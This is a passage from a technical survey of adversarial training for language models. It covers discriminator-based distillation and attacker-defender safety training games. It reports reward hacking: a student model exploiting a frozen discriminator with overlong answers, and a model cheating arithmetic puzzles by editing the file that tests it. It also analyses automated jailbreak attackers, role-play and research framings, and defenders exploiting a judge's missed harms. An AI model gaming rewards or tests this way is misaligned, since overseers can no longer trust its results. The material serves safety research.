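The evidence does not show precisely how much each of these causes contributed. Cooperative Training and the feature mover GAN avoided policy gradients and still did no better than maximum likelihood, which suggests that noisy rewards were not the only problem. ScratchGAN reduced the noise and trained reliably, but its output was still less varied. However, both comparisons changed several things at once, and all the models were small. He and colleagues warn against taking their results as a reason to give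 up on alternatives to maximum likelihood, since a different objective might reduce faults other than exposure bias, such as factual errors.

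## Learned discriminators as reward models for large language models

Adversarial training of text generators returned in 2025, this time starting from large language models that already write fluently. The discriminator is usually a copy of the same model with an added layer that gives each text a single score. A policy gradient method, usually GRPO, turns the scores into updates, and many of these systems add a KL penalty. Attackers and defenders learn by the same kind of update, but a fixed judge scores most of them, while the discriminator here keeps learning, as in a GAN.

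### Generative adversarial distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Companies that sell access to their best models usually release only the text of the answers, not the probabilities behind them, so the standard method is maximum likelihood training on the teacher's answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which treats the teacher's answers as real samples and the student's as generated ones.

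For each prompt, the discriminator $D$ scores the teacher's answer $y_T$ and a student's answer $y_S$, and it learns by lowering

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

GAD trains its discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss, which comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons. The loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same score and 0.13 when the teacher's answer leads by 2. R3GAN's relativistic loss has the same form, but GAD pairs two answers to the same prompt. GAD trains the student to raise $D(y_S)$, the score of its own answer. Because gradients can't pass back through sampled words, GAD uses GRPO, which compares eight student answers per prompt, with a KL weight of 0.001.

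Training starts with a warm-up of one pass through the data, in which the student learns from the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial passes follow, in which each batch updates both the student and the discriminator.

Chi and colleagues trained five student models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. The 200,000 training prompts came from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For testing, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer and rated both it and the student's answer from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means the ratings were equal. If the reference gets an 8, a score of 51 means the student got about 8.3. Each cell in the table gives the score on held-out LMSYS prompts, followed by the average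 over three other test sets.

| Student | Before distillation | Maximum likelihood | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 / 46.0 | 47.5 / 46.2 | 48.9 / 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 / 48.3 | 49.2 / 48.3 | 50.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 / 49.5 | 50.6 / 49.1 | 52.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 / 46.6 | 47.6 / 47.4 | 48.1 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 / 47.6 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 50.3 / 49.5 |

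The teacher scored 51.7 on the LMSYS prompts. In almost all comparisons with the other students, human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time.

Two details make the automatic scores less certain. For each experiment, Chi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length, which probably inflates the results slightly. GAD's answers were also longer. On the LMSYS prompts, the largest student's answers grew from 322 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. If GPT-4o gives longer answers higher scores, some of the gain comes from length.

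GAD also depends on a balance between the student and the discriminator. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the LMSYS prompts without the discriminator's warm-up, slightly below maximum likelihood, and 49.7 without the student's warm-up. Chi and colleagues attribute the second drop to a discriminator that could easily recognise the student's early answers. The 3-billion student scored 47.8 with a 7-billion discriminator and 48.9 with one of its own size.

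### Freezing the discriminator

In ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model, that model is trained once on a fixed dataset and then frozen. Chi and colleagues tested this setup with their own discriminator. They trained a student by maximum likelihood for one pass, froze it, and trained the discriminator on the student's answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used its scores as the student's reward.

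After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward. Its answers no longer resembled the teacher's and were up to 1,300 tokens long, close to the limit of 1,536. With a discriminator that kept learning, Chi and colleagues saw no exploitation over what they describe as thousands of steps. Their standard run has about 2,400 steps, roughly 1,600 of them adversarial.

The frozen GAN discriminators that Metz and colleagues tested failed in a similar way, because the generator moved to outputs that they scored wrongly. If a frozen discriminator mistakenly gives very long answers high scores, it keeps rewarding them. A discriminator that is still learning is trained on those answers in its next batch, where they are labelled as the student's, and it lowers their score.

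Continuing to train the discriminator does not always keep answer length steady, however. In story-writing experiments in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length. The length of the student's stories swung widely even though the discriminator kept learning throughout.

### The reward an ideal discriminator gives

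The Bradley–Terry loss has an exact solution. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive it for any negatives, which are the answers that the discriminator learns to score below the teacher's. Let $\tau(y)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to a prompt, and let $q(y)$ be its probability among the negatives. For two possible answers $i$ and $j$, the loss depends on the difference $d$ between their scores through

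$$\tau_i q_j \log(1+e^{-d}) + \tau_j q_i \log(1+e^{d})$$

The first term covers pairs in which the teacher gave $i$ and the negative is $j$, and the second covers the reverse. The sum is smallest when $e^d = \tau_i q_j / (\tau_j q_i)$. The score that satisfies this for every pair at once is

$$r^*(y) = \log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)} + c$$

where $c$ may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. GRPO subtracts the group average, so $c$ has no effect on training.

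In GAD the negatives are the current student's answers, so $q$ is the student's own distribution $\pi_\theta$. The average policy gradient with this reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\tau(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = -\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\tau)$$

With a perfect discriminator, the student would therefore reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from itself to the teacher. The similar formula in the ScratchGAN paper has no logarithm and gives the maximum likelihood gradient, which reduces the divergence in the other direction.

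The direction of the divergence affects how varied the student's answers are. Suppose the teacher gives two kinds of answer equally often and the student gives only one of them. The divergence that GAD reduces is then $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the one that maximum likelihood reduces is infinite. Both are zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly, so a student able to do that would minimize either one without dropping any kind of answer. GAD trains a weaker student to drop kinds of answer that the student can't produce well.

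Chi and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment, where the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student could produce only a single bell curve. Maximum likelihood spread the student over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on the region it could reach. They regard this concentration as an advantage for distillation, since a small model trained to cover everything may do much of it badly. However, the training objective still allows a loss of variety, even with a perfect discriminator. GRPO also rescales the scores in each group, so real training follows the formula only approximately.

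### Replaying old answers

The ideal reward depends on the negatives, which in GAD change with every update of the student. Ma and colleagues give an example with three kinds of answer: correct answers, invented answers and unhelpful refusals. If an update makes the student switch from inventing answers to refusing, invented answers disappear from the discriminator's training data. The discriminator may then stop scoring them low, although the student could easily return to them. This is the forgetting that Thanh-Tung and Tran studied in image GANs.

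Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons, each with its prompt, the teacher's answer and the student's answer. They call the stored answers persistent negatives. Half of each discriminator batch of 256 comes from this pool, so the discriminator trains on no more data than it would without the pool. The student still learns only from its own new answers.

With the pool, $q$ becomes an average of the current student and recent ones. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and an update has just moved the student to 20 percent A and 80 percent B. An ideal discriminator trained against only the current student scores A above B by $\log 16$, about 2.77. If the answers in the pool are half A and half B, and $q$ weights the pool and the current student equally, the difference falls to about 2.01. The student still learns to prefer A, but one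 unusual update changes the reward less.

The pool also introduces a systematic error. If the student now matches the teacher exactly, the ideal reward without a pool is the same for A and B, so the student has no incentive to change. With the same pool of half A and half B, the reward for A is still 0.77 higher, and the student would learn to produce A more often than the teacher does. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the learned reward more accurate if it reduces the random error by more than it adds in systematic error, but they assume this condition holds and don't establish it for their models. Their pool covers only about 16 training steps, which keeps the systematic error small but also limits what the discriminator can remember.

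Persistent negatives beat GAD in all 24 combinations of two students, three judge models and four test sets, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the student and the judge. Ma and colleagues don't count these as 24 independent tests because the combinations share prompts and reference answers, but three paired runs for each student add some support.

They also measured the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above a new student answer. In one run of 748 updates, accuracy fell below 50 percent six times under GAD and once with the pool, and its standard deviation over time was 0.087 under GAD and 0.068 with the pool. Accuracy depends on both the discriminator and the student, so this can't show that a steadier discriminator caused the better scores.

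Average discriminator accuracy was 89 percent under GAD and 90 percent with the pool, whereas it would be 50 percent if the student matched the teacher. Training therefore improved the students but left the game far from the equilibrium of GAN theory.

Other recent systems also keep a pool of old samples. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes buffers for positive and negative examples, several discriminator steps per policy update, and a cap on the size of each reward. According to the paper, these three measures together reduce behaviour that resembles mode collapse.

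### Scores too close together

The discriminator's loss compares the student's answers with the teacher's, while GRPO compares the student's answers with each other. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two objectives conflict. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers score 1 and −1. The average loss is 0.18. If both student answers scored 0, their average score would be the same, but the loss would fall to 0.13. For any fixed average score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers get the same score, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

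This seems to contradict the ideal reward, which differs between answers, but Ma and colleagues' result assumes that teacher and student can both give every possible answer and that the discriminator has learned from all possible pairs. In a real batch, the student's long answers almost never match the teacher's, so the discriminator can much more easily give all the student's answers the same score.

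Slightly different scores can be worse than identical ones because GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1.00 and 1.01 therefore produce almost the same update as scores of 1 and 3, even if the small difference is only noise. In a GAD run of 1,500 steps, Cui and colleagues found that about 8.5 percent of groups had a spread below 15 percent of the overall spread at the start, middle and end of training. Doubling the number of answers per prompt hardly helped.

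They therefore add a term to the discriminator's loss that pulls the scores in each group towards the spacing of a bell curve, and then stretch the larger differences before GRPO uses them. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on the LMSYS prompts, this raised the score from 48.4 to 50.2 with almost no extra computation.

Their comparison is also an independent test of GAD, and the results are weaker than the original ones. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD scored higher than maximum likelihood on the LMSYS prompts for three of four students. But it beat the reference answer more often than maximum likelihood did for only one student. These runs used one adversarial pass, while Chi and colleagues used two, and two of the four students were smaller than any in the original paper, so the results don't refute the earlier ones.

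### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

In GAD the discriminator is the only source of reward. For many tasks a program can also check whether an answer is correct, for example by running a piece of code on test cases. Damani and colleagues combine such a verifier with a discriminator that learns to tell human-written answers from the model's. Their method, VARL, gives an answer $y$ the reward

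$$R(y) = \begin{cases} D(\phi(y)) & \text{if } y \text{ passes the verifier} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a human wrote the answer, and $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, such as the final code without the reasoning before it.

Using the discriminator's probability $D$ as the reward keeps every reward between 0 and 1. With the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, a correct answer that the discriminator rated 20 percent likely to be human would get −1.39 and a wrong answer would get 0, so the model would get a higher reward for being wrong.

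Damani and colleagues use several measures to keep the two models balanced.

- The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps.
- It trains only on model answers that pass the verifier. The reward uses its score only for these answers, and learning to spot wrong ones would duplicate the verifier's work.
- Half of the model answers it trains on come from a buffer of the most recent passing answers. The other half come from a roughly uniform random sample of all passing answers so far, which reaches back to the start of training.
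- It stops updating whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80 percent or higher.

VARL was compared with reinforcement learning using the verifier alone on three tasks. In the first, the model repaired faulty Python programs that came with human fixes. VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50 to 65 percent, similar to training with the verifier alone, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. The model trained with only the verifier tended to rewrite whole programs.

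For story writing, VARL replaced the verifier with a language model judge that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the share of comparisons won from 2 to 22 percent. Stories from training on this judge alone won slightly more often, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human stories. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human mix of styles.

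The third task, Countdown-Code, consists of arithmetic puzzles in which the model can cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. Trained with the verifier alone, the model learned to cheat. With VARL, the share of puzzles it truly solved rose from 20 to 60 percent, and it cheated about 1 percent of the time, even though 10 percent of its example answers contained cheating. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell back. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating was common, the discriminator used it to identify the model's answers and gave those answers a lower reward.

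They also varied three parts of the method, starting with the KL penalty, which they tested as a substitute for the discriminator. At all three penalty strengths, including zero, the model trained with the verifier alone cheated in more than 96 percent of its answers. A KL penalty adds up the changes in word probabilities, so it can stay small when a cheating answer reuses most of the words and patterns of an honest one. The discriminator scores the whole answer and can detect the cheating directly.

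The second was the discriminator's input for stories. Training was steadier and the reward higher when the discriminator was given short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead of the full text. The third was how the two scores were combined. Adding them instead of multiplying them made little difference for program repair but worked worse on the puzzles. A cheating answer that passes the verifier gets a reward of at least 1 if the scores are added, but close to 0 if they are multiplied and the discriminator recognises it.

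None of these comparisons isolates the buffers, the 20 warm-up steps or the 80 percent limit. Ma and colleagues' experiments changed only the discriminator's negatives, so they are better evidence for replay in language models.

### What has changed since the first text GANs

Unlike most early text GANs, the new methods usually do better than maximum likelihood on the same data, but the margin varies widely. In Ma and colleagues' runs, GAD's average lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge.

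The models' starting point is probably the most important difference. SeqGAN trained slowly and unstably if its pretraining was too short. When Chi and colleagues skipped the student's warm-up, the student's score fell by only about a point, because it was already a fluent assistant that had learned from far more text than any early GAN. Such a student often samples good answers, so the rewards are informative from the first step. The discriminator also starts as a pretrained language model. GAD draws about 2,000 answers per update, compared with 512 or 768 texts for ScratchGAN, which makes the policy gradient less noisy. No experiment has separated the effects of these changes.

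Because the text is sampled, gradients still can't pass from the discriminator back through the words to the model, and equal scores still give the model no training signal. Training also remains unstable. Damani and colleagues list instability from a changing reward as a main limitation, which they reduced through engineering but did not eliminate. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports the same difficulty in a system that generates chords.

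There is still little evidence on variety. The chat scores are based on one answer at a time, so a model can improve its score by writing safer, less varied text, a weakness Caccia and colleagues found in earlier tests of text GANs. Ma and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word when generating test answers, so each prompt had only one answer and their scores could not reveal a loss of variety. Damani and colleagues measured variety, but only for stories, and mainly compared their method with other ways of training the same model.

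It is also disputed whether distillation needs an adversary. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects the student's answers once, before any training, and after a short warm-up uses DPO to train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own old ones. This matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, ran about ten times faster and used 27 percent less peak memory. The method relies on the teacher being clearly better than the student, so that the student's old answers are nearly always the worse ones. Chen and colleagues add that the old answers become less informative as the student moves away from them. A discriminator that keeps training on the student's current answers should help most at that point.

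## How the attacker-defender game differs in structure from a GAN

Distillation with a learned discriminator keeps the basic structure of a GAN, because the network that scores the text is also one of the players. In attacker-defender training, by contrast, both players write text, and in most systems a judge outside the game scores it. This also changes the training dynamics. The simplest form of the attacker-defender game has no rotation, although real language models probably don't play it in that form.

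### Three systems

Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2025, uses one model for both roles, with different instructions for each. In each role, the model first writes reasoning that the other role never sees. A classifier then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns points for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for complying with benign ones, and the attacker receives the opposite score. Both roles also earn points for using the required format, and the attacker earns some for keeping the intent of the seed request, so only the points based on the classifier's labels are zero-sum.

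AdvGame (December 2025), by Paulus and colleagues, trains the attacker and defender as two separate models. For each seed request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each of them twice. A judge picks the better answer to each prompt and then the better prompt. If the seed is harmful, the defender should deflect by giving safe information on a related subject, and the attacker tries to make it comply. If the seed is benign, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to make it deflect. Gibberish helps neither player, because it is neither compliance nor deflection.

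AdvGRPO (June 2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues, also has two models but updates only one at a time. The attacker gets one score for how far the answer fulfils the harmful request and another for its prompt, which must be coherent, follow an assigned strategy and stay faithful to the request. Attackers that reason before writing get a third score for their reasoning. The attacker first trains alone against a frozen model, and joint training starts from that trained attacker.

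| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One, in both roles | Two | Two |
| Updates | Both roles together | Both models in every step | One model at a time, switching every ten steps |
| Rewards | Opposite game rewards, plus points for format and faithfulness | Opposite goals, judged in pairs | Opposite signs on the attack score, plus scores for prompt quality and helpfulness |
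| Benign requests | The attacker rewrites them | The attacker rewrites them | The defender receives them unchanged |

### A best answer that doesn't depend on the attacker

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, write the expected payoff of the zero-sum game as a sum over prompts:

$$V(\pi_A, \pi_D) = \sum_x \pi_A(x) \sum_y \pi_D(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The attacker sends prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_A(x)$, and the defender gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_D(y \mid x)$. The defender is trained to raise the safety score $r$.

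Suppose the defender can choose its answer to each prompt without affecting its answers to other prompts. The probability $\pi_A(x)$ that the attacker sends prompt $x$ multiplies the payoff of every answer to $x$ equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is best unless it is zero, in which case the answer doesn't matter. An answer that scores 0.5 is better than one that scores −1 whether the attacker sends the prompt in half of all rounds or once in a million. The defender therefore has a strategy that is best against every attacker.

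A GAN's discriminator has no such strategy, because its best output for an image depends on how common the image is among real and generated samples. If the best output for some kind of image is ¾ and the generator then makes that kind nine times as often, the best output falls to ¼. The generator can always change the discriminator's best output in this way, but an attacker cannot change the best response to a prompt for a defender that answers each prompt separately.

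Paulus and colleagues use this argument to show that their game has a unique equilibrium. They include a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for each player, and the defender's best strategy is then

$$\pi_D^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_D(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R_D$ is the defender's reward. The attacker's probability does not appear in this formula. With the defender's strategy settled, the attacker faces an ordinary optimisation problem with a solution of the same form:

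$$\pi_A^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\bar R_A(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\bar R_A(x)$ is the attacker's average reward for prompt $x$ against that defender, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now the attacker's reference model. The formula holds for each seed request separately.

The penalties make the solution unique. Without them, if two answers tied for best, any mixture of the two would also be a best strategy. La Malfa and colleagues show that the equilibria of the game without penalties range from a defender that refuses everything to one that always gives the ideal answer. The attacker's penalty also keeps the probability of every readable prompt above zero, so the defender can't ignore any of them.

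The unique equilibrium can still be unsafe. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 80 percent of the time and a safe one 20 percent of the time, with a reward of 0 for the harmful answer and 1 for the safe one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the equilibrium defender gives the safe answer about 65 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Paulus and colleagues used in training, it gives the safe answer about 99.98 percent of the time.

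This structure removes rotation. With one parameter per player, the defender's first, the Jacobian at the equilibrium has the form

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -a & 0 \\ c & -b \end{pmatrix}$$

The upper right entry measures how much the defender's gradient changes when the attacker moves. It is zero because, at the equilibrium, the defender's gradient is zero on every prompt separately, so it stays zero when the attacker sends some prompts more often. The eigenvalues are $-a$ and $-b$, which are real however strongly the attacker responds to the defender through $c$. With many parameters the eigenvalues are still real, because each player's own block of the Jacobian is symmetric. In the Dirac-GAN, both off-diagonal entries are nonzero and have opposite signs, which produces the circle.

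The attacker still affects how fast the defender learns, because the defender's policy gradient for a prompt is, on average, proportional to the probability that the attacker sends it. If the attacker sends a prompt a hundredth as often, the defender's average update for it is a hundredth as large.

### What brings the rotation back

Paulus and colleagues assume that the policies are tabular, meaning that the defender has a separate, freely adjustable set of probabilities for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table for all 20-token prompts would need $10^{100}$ rows. A real defender has a few billion weights, and nearly all of them affect its answers to every prompt. Sharing weights across prompts makes the training useful, since a defender with a separate row for each prompt would learn nothing about attacks it had not seen. But it also means that an update that improves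 one answer can make another worse, and the best compromise depends on how often the attacker sends each prompt.

The following illustration reduces this to two framings. The attacker can present a harmful request as role-play or as academic research, and the defender can guard against only one of these at a time. An attack succeeds if it uses the unguarded framing. This is the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Let the attacker use role-play with probability $\tfrac12 + a$ and the defender guard against role-play with probability $\tfrac12 + b$. The attack success rate is then

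$$\left(\tfrac12 + a\right)\left(\tfrac12 - b\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - a\right)\left(\tfrac12 + b\right) = \tfrac12 - 2ab$$

The attacker tries to raise the attack success rate and the defender tries to lower it, so apart from a constant and a factor of −2, the game has the payoff $xy$. If the attacker uses role-play 80 percent of the time and the defender guards against it only 20 percent of the time, 68 percent of attacks succeed. The defender then shifts its guard to role-play, the attacker switches to research, the defender follows, and the attacker returns to role-play. The only equilibrium is the even split, where half of all attacks succeed. The eigenvalues of the gradient dynamics there are $\pm 2i$. With simultaneous steps of size 0.05, the players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and slowly spiral outward.

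Giving the defender more capacity does not remove the rotation until the capacity limit disappears. Suppose the defender can divide 1.5 units of guarding between the two framings, with at most one unit on each. The success rate becomes $\tfrac14 - 2ab$, where $b$ is the shift away from an equal division. The average success rate has halved, but the product term is unchanged, so the players circle as before within a narrower range. With two units, the defender can guard both framings fully, so no attack succeeds and the rotation stops.

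A model with billions of weights can learn to refuse two framings. A more realistic limit is that benign requests use the same framings, and the defender loses the reward for being helpful if it refuses them. The example also leaves out the KL penalties, which would damp the motion.

Rotation can also return because the defender cannot tell harmful requests from benign ones. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium defender depends on the seed request and on whether it is harmful, while the trained defender sees only the attacker's prompt and has to infer the rest. If the same prompt can come from either kind of seed, the defender's best answer depends on the share of harmful seeds behind it. When harmful and benign seeds are equally common, this share is

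$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_A(x \mid \text{harmful})}{\pi_A(x \mid \text{harmful}) + \pi_A(x \mid \text{benign})}$$

This has the same form as the ideal GAN discriminator. The attacker can change the share by changing how often it uses each wording, so it can now move the defender's target.

Suppose a request can be worded in only two ways, X and Z, and either wording can express a harmful or a benign request equally well. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a harmful request uses X minus the probability that a benign one does, and let $\kappa$ be the defender's rate of complying with X minus its rate for Z. The attacker gains by moving harmful requests to the wording the defender complies with more, so $\delta$ rises when $\kappa$ is positive. The defender gains by complying less with the wording that harmful requests favour, so $\kappa$ falls when $\delta$ is positive. This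 is the $xy$ game again, with its resting point at $\delta = \kappa = 0$.

In AdvGRPO the benign requests come from a fixed dataset, so $\delta$ can reach zero only if harmful requests use each wording exactly as often as the benign ones do. This game closely resembles a GAN, with the benign requests as the real data, the attacker as the generator and the defender as the discriminator. How often the resemblance matters depends on how many harmful requests an attacker can word exactly like benign ones without losing their purpose. It matters less in Self-RedTeam, where the classifier judges whether the prompt itself is harmful, so identical prompts get the same label regardless of seed.

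### One score instead of a gradient

Rotation also requires each player to learn from the other, and an attacker gets much less feedback than a generator. For a 256 × 256 colour image, a discriminator supplies 196,608 derivatives, one for each value in the image. An attacker gets one score, or a few, for the whole prompt.

The attack score is also noisier than the score in a text GAN, because it depends on two random steps, the attacker sampling a prompt and the defender sampling an answer. Suppose one prompt works 30 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the defender answers each once. If the judge marks each attack as a success or a failure, the two prompts get the same mark 66 percent of the time. The better prompt scores higher in 27 percent of cases and the worse one in 7 percent.

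Like GRPO in general, AdvGRPO compares attempts at the same request within a group, so the attacker learns nothing from the attack scores in a group if they are all the same. If each attack has a 1 percent chance of success and every failure gets the same score, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no success, and the attacker learns nothing from them about getting past the defender.

When all of an attacker's attempts get the same score, the scores give it nothing to learn from. A GAN's generator has a similar problem when the discriminator confidently rejects all its images, but each rejected image still has a small gradient that a stronger generator loss can magnify.

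A GAN generator has no second source of reward when the discriminator reliably rejects its samples, but the attacker can keep updating even when all its attempts fail. AdvGRPO normalises each kind of score separately, adds the results and rescales the sum across the batch. Suppose four attempts all fail completely but get 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for prompt quality. After normalisation, the attack scores contribute zero and the prompt scores contribute about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If every group in the batch looks like this, the rescaling brings the update to full strength, but the update only trains the attacker to write better-formed prompts, not more successful ones.

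The defender's safety signal disappears at the same time, because when all the answers in a group are equally safe, their safety rewards also have no spread. Its remaining reward then comes from benign requests, which train it to be helpful. This could gradually weaken its defences until some attacks work again and the safety signal returns.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the defender dominates if both models start untrained, since deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. They solved this by training the attacker first, so that the defender's scores vary from the beginning. SeqGAN needed a long pretraining phase for a similar reason, but its weaker player was learning to write realistic text, while the attacker is learning to find weaknesses in a particular model.

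### No data to fix the end point

In a GAN, the real samples determine where training should end, because the discriminator can gain from any mismatch between them and the generated samples. The tabular attacker-defender game has no such check on the attacker. Once the defender answers every prompt as well as possible, it cannot gain by changing its answers when the mix of prompts changes. An equilibrium can therefore include an attacker that repeats a single prompt or one that uses thousands, if the prompts earn it equal scores.

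With a KL penalty, the reference model plays the role that the data plays in a GAN. If the defender handles all prompts equally well, $\bar R_A(x)$ is the same for each of them, and the attacker's best strategy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ restricted to prompts that keep the intent of the seed. At this ideal end point, the attacker is back at the distribution it started from, apart from that restriction, whereas a GAN's generator has learned the data distribution.

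The defender needs an anchor as well, because a safety score contains little information about what makes a conversation good. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained only on the game's rewards became safer but worse at open-ended conversation. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its answers with another model's, fell from 19.2 to 10.5 percent, and its answers shrank by about 75 percent. Adding maximum likelihood training on 30,000 chat examples during the game brought the win rate back up to 16.3 percent. The starting model had written the answers in those examples, so this anchor also preserves earlier behaviour and does not supply a new target.

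### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam departs furthest from a GAN, because its two players share all their weights $\theta$. La Malfa and colleagues describe the combined update as

$$\nabla_\theta J_D + \nabla_\theta J_A = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right) \right]$$

where $J_D$ and $J_A$ are the defender's and attacker's objectives. Read literally, the left-hand side is zero, because in a zero-sum game $J_A = -J_D$ for every setting of the shared weights. The right-hand side is still a fair description of training, in which each role learns only from the words that it wrote itself.

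If the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive and the update makes the answer more likely and the prompt less likely. If the attack succeeds, $r$ is negative and the update does the reverse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these two effects conflict because they act on the same weights. In their view, the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles, and training settles into "self-consistency", with little adversarial pressure on the defender.

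Two separate models would receive the same two pushes, however, so the signs alone don't establish a problem. The effect of sharing depends on how the pushes overlap. Let $g_D$ be the part of the update that comes from the defender's words and $g_A$ the part that comes from the attacker's. After a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_D + g_A$, each role's progress against a frozen copy of the other is

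$$\text{defender: } \eta\left(\|g_D\|^2 + g_A \cdot g_D\right), \qquad \text{attacker: } \eta\left(\|g_A\|^2 + g_A \cdot g_D\right)$$

The term $g_A \cdot g_D$ arises only when the attacker and defender share weights. If $g_A$ and $g_D$ both have length 1 and their dot product is −0.5, each role makes half as much progress as it would with its own weights. This loss would not be visible in the run's own scores, because the score between the two updated roles changes by $\eta(\|g_D\|^2 - \|g_A\|^2)$ with or without sharing. Detecting that both roles are weaker than they could have been requires testing them against outside opponents.

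Liu and colleagues report that their attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks, as if the defender's training had spread to the attacker's role. They regard this as a useful safeguard, since a released defender that could also write attacks would be a risk. Paulus and colleagues instead use separate models, because they consider any model that can write harmful attacks when prompted correctly to be unsafe as a defender.

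La Malfa and colleagues' own method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the shared model and trains a small adapter for each role, a set of extra weights that adds roughly 1 to 3 percent to the model's size. The attacker can then influence the defender only through the prompts it sends, as in a game between two models. On 100 harmful requests, attackers with their own adapters succeeded against Self-RedTeam's defenders 17 to 18 percent of the time, while Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded against the adapter-based defenders 6 percent of the time. This fits the idea of a hidden weakness in both roles, but the two methods also differ in how many weights they train, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

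## What a fixed harmfulness judge changes

Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the judge in most attacker-defender systems stays the same throughout training and tests for harm instead of estimating where a text came from.

### What the two scorers measure

A learned discriminator measures how far a player's output is from a reference distribution. In adversarial distillation, the ideal score for an answer is, up to a constant, the log of the ratio between how often the teacher gives it and how often the student does. If the teacher gives a certain kind of answer 20 percent of the time and the student 10 percent, the score is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the student's rate rises to 20 percent, the score for the same answer falls to 0, and at 40 percent it falls to −0.69.

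A harmfulness judge scores the text itself, so an answer that scores 0.9 for harm gets the same score whether the defender writes it once or in every round.

A fixed judge makes training simpler. A single model that learns from it is maximizing one unchanging function, so the model cannot cycle. With an attacker and a defender, any cycling must come from the two models reacting to each other, because the judge does not change. Scores also stay comparable over time, so researchers can run saved attacks from step 100 against the defender from step 500 and see whether it has improved. A GAN discriminator's accuracy is harder to interpret, because a fall to 50 percent can mean that the generator has matched the data or that the discriminator has got worse.

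The disadvantage is that the judge's mistakes also stay the same, so both players can learn them.

### How a small error grows

A judge rewards the attacker when it marks a harmless answer as harmful (a false positive), and rewards the defender when it passes a harmful answer as safe (a false negative). Either model can benefit from these errors without information about the judge, because a policy gradient makes high-scoring text more likely whether or not the score was correct.

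Suppose the judge misses about one harmful answer in 80 before training. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the defender's best strategy weights each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$, the shares change as follows.

| Kind of answer | Judge's safety score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the judge detects it | 0 | 80% | 0.1% |
| Safe | 0.8 | 19% | 71.9% |
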